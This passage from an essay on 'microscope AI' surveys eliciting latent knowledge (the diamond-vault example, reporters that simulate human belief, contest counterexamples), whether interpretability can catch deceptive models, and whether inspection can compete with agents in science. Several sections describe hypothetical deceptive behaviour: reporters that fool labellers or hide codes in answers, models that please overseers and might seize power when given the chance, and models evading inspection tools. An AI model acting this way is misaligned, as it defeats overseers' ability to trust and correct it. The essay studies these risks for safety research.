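Even if a model has accurate beliefs, someone inspecting its internals has to find them among everything else it represents. The poker program, for example, might represent its real hand, the hand it is pretending to have, and the hand its opponent thinks it has. Someone who found only the last of these would fall for the bluff despite reading the internals correctly.

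*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The AI system that controls the vault's defenses contains a predictor, which takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions that are predicted to lead to a video people like, meaning one that shows the diamond still there.

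Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false image of it. The predictor isn't lying, since the camera will show a diamond. But to predict this correctly, it presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated plan could fool them too.

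The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct training answers for situations they fully understand, and the reporter then answers the same questions about situations they don't.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's beliefs into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The human simulator infers what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

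| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | No |

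The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so their training loss on those cases is the same. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples because the video fooled them, the direct translator will match only 990 of the labels, while the human simulator will match all 1,000.

This is a serious problem for microscope AI, because it appears where a model knows more than people do. It affects any tool that learns from human labels, including linear probes and the language models that read activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and it might find one feature for "the diamond is in the vault" and another for "the viewer sees a diamond". A researcher would still have to tell them apart, which she could do by staging a theft that the camera misses and seeing which feature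 switches off. This test only works for tricks that people have thought of and can stage.

#### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organization, held a contest for solutions. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave prizes to ideas that survived all the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to the main groups of proposals.

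One proposal was to penalize sudden jumps in a model's answers during training, because a small change in the world should usually cause only a small change in an honest answer. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera with a film of the untouched room playing on it. He takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each one after that. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's switch from "gone" to "there".

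This works only if similar situations produce similar activations. A predictor might instead store its beliefs in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then also change abruptly after a small change in the activations.

Other proposals ran into different problems:

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
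|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations | Use the activations as random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible |
| Penalize reporters that could help predict human beliefs | Scramble the human simulation so that nothing else can use it |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | Hide a code in answers that people can't check |
| Limit how many activations the reporter can use | Simulate the person, which sometimes takes fewer activations than finding the truth |
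| Compress the predictor's activations first | Compress them into a description of what a person would believe |

These counterexamples are hypothetical. The Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any method for which it can describe one plausible way to fail. It admits that some counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions. Real training might well favor the direct translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible, but they want a reason to expect it.

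One prizewinning idea, similar to the interventions in earlier sections, is to change the predictor's activations just enough to change the reporter's answer from "there" to "gone", rerun the rest of the prediction, and see what else changes. If the reporter is reading the diamond's real location, the rest of the prediction should change as if the diamond were missing.

#### Where the problem stands

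Christiano and colleagues were optimistic in 2021 that a year's work would bring either significant progress or a clear idea of why the problem was hard. Later researchers mostly tested practical methods on real language models. Burns and colleagues' method relies on logical consistency instead of labels, but a human simulator's answers can be consistent too. A person who is 90% sure that the diamond is there is also 10% sure that it isn't, so the method could find what people believe instead of what the model knows.

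Karvonen and colleagues' activation readers learn from labels, but they can recover some secrets that a model has learned to conceal. These tests show that activations can contain information that the model's answers leave out. However, the experimenters already knew the secrets, so the tests don't show that the readers would give the correct answer when everyone shares a false belief.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes the underlying difficulty as the lack of "surefire ways" to understand what models believe. None of the practical methods removes this difficulty, because none is guaranteed to find the truth when it differs from what people believe.

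### A model that is not thinking about lying

People can inspect a model only while it is doing a particular task. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at the time. A robot that cleans a factory has no reason to plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had the chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still do it if the chance came. It might behave well simply because it has concluded that pleasing an obvious overseer is a good general strategy.

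This is a strong objection to using inspection to certify that a model is safe. It matters less to a biologist who wants to know what a model has learned about proteins, because she doesn't need to know what the model would do with power. But she faces a related problem. As the guessing game showed, a model may know something without using it for the current input, so if she finds no trace of a belief, she can't conclude that the model doesn't hold it.

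Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that new research shouldn't be judged by whether anyone can already see how it will help, since breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this defense would excuse any line of research, and that people have to examine each one's difficulties. Hubinger, whom the post had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, replied that the alternatives are even harder. For instance, overseers might read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the model need not write out its deception in a form they can recognize.

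*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to a more general worry that a network could, in theory, hide deception as securely as encryption hides a message, so that no inspector could find it. The essay accepts this but argues that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. It draws a comparison to software, where no method can verify every possible program but engineers have formally verified many useful ones. It also suggests that a model may use only a few high-level behaviors for each word it writes, in which case checking every word for deception could take little computation. The essay offers these as plausible scenarios and doesn't give any of them a probability above 50%.

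In a later comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that some of the post's claims were now wrong and that interpretability looked more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Tests since then have found serious weaknesses in these tools, so they are now a weaker reason to think interpretability is feasible.

Others see inspection as one safeguard among several. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that it can strengthen tests of a model's behavior but shouldn't be the only defense. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, is more hopeful. It points out that monitoring only a model's behavior can't reveal knowledge the model has but doesn't express, and it reports early signs that tools for reading internals keep working when a model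 is under pressure to evade them. Both positions are compatible with inspecting a model for evidence of deception, as long as nobody treats a lack of evidence as proof of honesty.

### Three kinds of model

The safety argument works best for a narrow scientific model, such as one that predicts proteins or classifies photographs of the retina. Its training data don't depend on what the people reading its internals believe, and it contains almost no information about people. Hubinger makes a similar case for what he calls STEM AI, a model trained only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Without a detailed model of human behavior, it would be much less able to deceive anyone. But he notes that such a model might create other models that do take people into account.

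A protein model's predictions aren't deceptive, so reading its activations doesn't protect biologists from deception, though it may show them something the predictions don't. The main danger is that the model has learned something false, such as a shortcut, in which case its activations will contain the same mistake.

Unlike the scientific model, a game player pursues a goal. AlphaZero chooses moves for their effect on the game. But its training never rewarded it for misleading people who study its activations, and nothing in chess would teach it that such people exist, so a grandmaster has no reason to suspect that a concept found inside it is meant to mislead. In poker, reading the internals might even expose a bluff, provided that the reader can tell the program's real hand from the one it is representing to its opponent. As with the scientific model, the reader still has to worry about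 mistakes, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones.

The argument is weakest for a general language model that has learned to act in the world. Its training data describe people, their false beliefs and the tools they use to inspect models. Further training may reward it for the results of its actions, which would encourage it to represent those results. It may also represent both the truth and what a user would like to hear, which makes the ELK problem hard to avoid. Its activations can still reveal information that its answers withhold, as the experiments with planted secrets showed, although questioning the model often worked better.

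With a model like this, a researcher can't assume that the activations are free of deception just because they aren't answers. She can look for the same belief with several tools that weren't used in training, and change the belief to see whether the model's behavior changes as expected. These tests still wouldn't show that the belief is true.

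## Can this compete with asking models or letting them act

Even where reading a model's internals is safer than trusting its answers, few people will do it if asking is quicker or an agent can do the whole job. Hubinger applies two tests to proposals for safe AI. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished product can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

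The cost of microscope AI includes training a predictor and extracting what it has learned. Hubinger expected the training to be affordable, given the success of language models such as GPT-2, but left open whether the extraction would be. Simon and Zou's later work is consistent with this. They inspected ESM-2, an existing model, so they did not have to pay for its training, but more than four fifths of the features they extracted matched nothing in their database of known biology.

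Hubinger was more uncertain about performance, because a microscope gives people knowledge but leaves them to act on it. A robot hand catching a falling cup has to adjust its grip many times a second, which is too fast for an engineer to do herself, however well she understands gripping. People are also too expensive for large numbers of small decisions. To screen a million payments a day at 30 seconds each, a bank would need more than 1,000 well-informed clerks working eight-hour days.

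Microscope AI has a better chance of competing when there are only a few important decisions to make. A company deciding whether to build a factory can afford to have a person make the choice, and better knowledge may be all that person needs. Hubinger adds that businesses might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people. He also gives AI research as an example, but this is less convincing because researchers make thousands of small choices while writing code and running experiments, as well as a few big ones about what to try.

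People might use what they learn from a microscope to safely build other systems for the jobs it can't do. For example, an engineer who learned from a model how to grip a cup could perhaps program a simple controller for a robot hand.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to giving information will lose out to agents. One reason is that people want results more than advice. A driver looks at a map to get somewhere, and would rather have a car that drives itself there.

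Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed, by a rule known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the time that the person takes, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. If the person takes half the time, an AI that is 100 times faster makes the whole process 1.98 times faster, and the speedup stays below 2 however fast the AI becomes. Microscope AI does badly by this measure because understanding a finding usually takes longer than approving an answer. If people took 90% of the time, even an instant AI would speed up the process by only about 11%.

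Gwern describes how this happened in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

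The essay's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a poison kills cells above some threshold dose, and the threshold has 1,000 possible values. A system that chooses which doses to test can halve the range each time and find the threshold in 10 tests, while one that learns from randomly picked doses would usually need hundreds. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

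This is a strong argument about performance, but it doesn't show that agents are safe enough to use. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

People can also inspect agents, as researchers did with AlphaZero. That would avoid the competition between agents and microscopes, but it would give up the safety that Hubinger hoped to gain by not building agents.

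#### Two ways that microscopes might survive

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah mostly agreed with Gwern and thought microscopes were unlikely to compete. His only objection was that people don't have to build agents. He thought agents were the default because many people thinking about advanced AI saw them as the shortest path to it. He could imagine two situations in which microscopes might compete.

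In one, AI researchers come to value different things. When Hubinger wrote the post in 2019, they earned academic credit mainly by setting records on benchmarks, whether or not anyone understood how their models worked. Olah wanted researchers to study models closely and design them deliberately, and he founded a journal, Distill, to publish that kind of work. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already had experience tracing circuits in brains and cells.

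In the other, the field stays as it is, but interpretability tools become very good and the largest group of AI developers has a strong lead over the next. That lead could let the group use microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe.

Neither situation exists in late 2026. Several companies are competing closely, and Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, is developing agents for scientific research.

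#### Is there anything left for a microscope to find?

Charbel-Raphaël, who also doubted that inspection could catch a deceptive model, criticized microscope AI in 2023, writing that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. McGrath and colleagues had looked inside AlphaZero only for concepts that chess players already knew, and Go players had learned from how programs played, without interpreting their weights. He compared the proposal to learning an advanced branch of mathematics by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

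He also argued that there is little for a microscope to find. If someone has already written a fact down, a search engine can retrieve it. If the fact isn't in the existing data, finding it requires an agent that can experiment or explore. That leaves patterns in the data that nobody has stated. Charbel-Raphaël thought that learning such patterns without exploring probably takes more ability than learning them by exploring, and perhaps a dangerous amount. He called this reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain.

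Microscope AI does depend on patterns that nobody has stated, but a model doesn't have to be dangerous to learn them. The retinal networks detected a difference between men's and women's eyes that specialists had missed, and they can do very little else. By 2023, inspection had also contributed to at least one discovery by helping mathematicians find the knot theorem. His point about Go has held up better.

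### What Go players learned from outputs

Schut and colleagues' leading example of machine-unique knowledge is a move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose this move, the 37th of the game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Commentators saw AlphaGo play the move, so nobody had to look inside the program to discover it.

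Go players have since learned a good deal from programs like this. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes the evidence. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves hardly changed until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. Their measure of quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

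Players might have improved for some other reason, so Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the new programs with players in the Korean army who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although military service could also have left the army players less time to practice.

Another study by Shin and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2023, found that new kinds of moves became more common and were associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they saw a remarkable increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021. So players were trying their own ideas or the programs', not just making fewer mistakes in familiar positions.

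Some of this may be imitation. Researchers who replayed 300 years of human games found that players had gradually come to choose the same moves as a superhuman program, with agreement rising steeply after 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. A player who copies an opening may not know why it works, and would also copy any mistakes in it. But players can also use the programs to review their own games as often as they like, almost for free, so a lesson taken from a network's activations would have to teach them something more than those reviews do.

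### Answers that are cheap to check

A language model that proves a theorem has to write out the reasoning, whereas a Go program gives only its move. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses one example, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast way to do it is likely to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

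OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but doesn't need to trust the model, because the theorem is true even if the model had a hidden goal. Mathematicians can then learn the new construction from the proof, so asking the model has given them both the answer and an explanation.

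This removes much of the safety argument for microscope AI in mathematics, but it only works when success can be defined exactly. For example, someone could ask a model for a program that sorts a list and then prove that it always sorts correctly, but the proof would not show whether the program also sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

Models have also made progress on calculations in physics. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his former field that he expected to be hard because of the amount of computation. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) reports that a month later, Claude had calculated the quantity he wanted. The calculation describes how particles interact in a simplified theory, to a very high level of precision.

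A correct answer may be unimportant. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes building tools for exact calculations with Claude. Claude then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until Schwartz brought in experts to steer the work towards questions that mattered in each field. Microscope AI has the same problem, since a faithful account of a protein feature may also be of no interest to biologists.

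### When every test is slow

When solutions are easy to check, researchers can generate thousands of candidates and keep the few that work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that this approach has improved results on mathematical problems open for decades, but that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Agents can compete in biology too. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an internal research model that designed small proteins intended to attach tightly to the toxins in scorpion venom. People gave the model one prompt and four follow-ups, and two companies then tested 211 designs in the laboratory. The laboratories could see whether a design bound to a toxin without knowing why it should work, but those five messages had led to more than 200 proteins that someone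 had to make and test.

Inspection could help when nobody can afford to test everything. Suppose a model suggests 200 molecules, of which 10 work, and a laboratory can afford to test 10. If it chooses at random, it can expect 0.5 successes. If inspection shows that 95 of the bad suggestions depend on a quirk of the training data, the laboratory can drop those and expect about 0.95 successes. Inspection would be less useful for this in mathematics, where a computer could check all 200 suggestions.

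Inspection has a clearer role with models of proteins, DNA or blood samples, because these models can't produce explanations in words. Biologists can also learn from them by changing the inputs and seeing how the outputs change. Nobody has measured how well inspection separates good predictions from bad ones in practice. The Alzheimer's researchers used inspection to decide what to test, but did not compare it with other ways of deciding.

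The need for better choices seems to be growing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that AI caused the backlogs to grow.

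A longer backlog of experiments makes it more valuable to know what a prediction is based on. But inspection also adds to the backlog, because any feature that nobody can explain is a possible experiment, and Simon and Zou's dictionaries contain 61,440 features across six layers. Scientists could also ask a language model to rank their existing hypotheses, which would be much quicker than inspecting a model's internals. Inspection would have to improve their choices enough to justify the extra work.

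### Agents that do the reading

Inspection takes a lot of human time. If a biologist spent ten minutes on each of those 61,440 features, she would need about five years of full-time work. Automated interpretability gives this work to AI. Simon and Zou's language model only described features from examples that the researchers had selected. An agent can also choose which feature to study, test its description on new inputs, and revise the description if it fails.

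This could make extraction easy enough to pass Hubinger's first test, but the same progress also improves the alternatives. An agent that can work out what a protein model has learned may also be able to design a protein, and a company that wants a drug would probably choose the design.

Using agents to read a model's internals also weakens the safety argument for this approach, which was that developers could learn from a model by inspecting it instead of building an agent.

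Researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading report by using a weaker model to interpret the internals, since a model too simple to plan a deception can still label features. But a weaker model may miss good evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator did.

An agent can be honest and still do bad research. Poldrack (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, warns that agents may repeat human failures such as selectively reporting analyses or declaring success too early. Poldrack's system, Brain Researcher, sets rules for agents that analyze brain scans, covering which analyses they may run, which checks they must make and how much they may claim. Across seven models, the rules raised how often agents picked the right tool first, from 23.3% to 93.6%. The rate of verifiable grounding, which means linking the work to evidence that others can check, rose from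 4.6% to 22.0%, a large improvement that still left most of the work without such grounding.

Brain Researcher also repeats an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the result changes. Agents that interpret models could do the same by training several sparse autoencoders and keeping only the findings that recur. The extra work would be tedious for a person but not for an agent.

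### Models that people can read from the start

A model can predict a system accurately without helping anyone understand it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. One alternative is to have AI write an explicit scientific model, so nobody has to extract one from a network. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's website, presents a three-step program for this, covering how to constrain, build and interpret models.

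The same three researchers worked on a method called ModelSMC, which Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, introduced. Each candidate model is a computer program that simulates a mechanism, such as the way a hormone controls potassium in the blood. A language model writes the programs, and ModelSMC gives each one a weight according to how well it accounts for the data:

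weight(m) ∝ ∏ⱼ ∫ p(xⱼ | m, θ) p(θ) dθ

Here m is the program, xⱼ is one observation, and θ stands for the program's unknown settings, such as how quickly the hormone breaks down. The integral averages the fit over all plausible settings, and the product combines the results for all observations.

Averaging over settings favors programs that fit the data without a precisely chosen setting. Suppose there is one observation and ten equally plausible settings. Program A gives the observation a probability of 0.9 at one setting and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.09. Program B gives it 0.3 at every setting, so its average is 0.3. B gets more than three times as much weight, even though A fits the observation better at its best setting than B does at any setting.

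When a few programs have most of the weight, ModelSMC copies those and drops the low-weight ones. The language model then revises some of the programs, using comments on how earlier versions performed, and the process repeats. This produces a set of weighted explanations rather than a single one.

Wahl and colleagues tested this on an existing simulation of the kidney. They replaced the part that describes the hormone aldosterone with a constant and used ModelSMC to infer what was missing. The data covered four diets, with measurements at only five times for each. ModelSMC gave nearly all the weight to programs that closely resembled the original mechanism. This is impressive with so little data, but other researchers had published the original in 2022, so the language model may have seen it in training.

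ModelSMC also searched for ways to improve the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how nerve cells fire. The search was for additional ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, that would make the model fit ten real recordings better. In nine of ten runs, the best-supported change was a slow potassium channel called the M-type. The data were not sufficient to determine which other channels belonged with it. A biologist can see that uncertainty in the weights and design an experiment to resolve it.

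ModelSMC did not fit the data better than simpler methods. A version that revised one program at a time had better median scores on all three test problems, though the team describes the results as comparable. The method also takes a lot of computation, and it can only find mechanisms that the language model proposes. Wahl and colleagues leave open whether such systems will discover anything new or mostly rediscover known mechanisms.

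*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) presents SciExplorer, a related system in which an AI agent controls the experiment. The agent starts with almost no information about a physical system, such as a damped double pendulum, and tries to find its equations. It recovered the correct model for many systems but did worse on complex or unusual ones. In a real experiment, scientists could check the agent's equations against new measurements. Its weaker performance on unusual systems is a serious limitation, because a new law would be most likely to turn up there.

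Explicit models avoid the problem of faithfulness because people read the same program that makes the predictions, though that program can still describe the system incorrectly. This approach competes strongly with microscope AI for systems that a few hundred lines of code can describe, such as a kidney or a nerve cell. It is less promising for protein sequences or photographs of the retina, because nobody knows how to write a short program that predicts as well as a neural network in those areas.

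### Does extracted knowledge speed up AI?

If microscope AI became competitive, it might also help people build more powerful AI, including the agents it was supposed to replace, because understanding why a model works makes it easier to improve. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah accepts that interpretability research probably speeds up AI and that this is partly bad, but he is willing to bet that the benefits are greater.

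Olah's argument depends on whether people who understand models can design better ones than automated methods, such as programs that search through possible network designs. If they can, AI will advance faster, but developers will also switch to designing systems they understand, which he expects to help considerably with safety. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up AI much, but people can still use it to check models for problems.

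In an intermediate case, a discovery might make models cheaper or faster without persuading developers to change how they design them, which would speed up AI progress but add very little safety. Charbel-Raphaël pointed to researchers who had made models run faster with a method very similar to the logit lens, a tool for reading a network's middle layers.

The danger also depends on what people extract. A new fact about elliptic curves or the retina won't help anyone build a better language model, but a discovery about how language models reason might. Some of the acceleration would be deliberate, since Hubinger hoped people would use what they learned from microscopes to build other AI systems.
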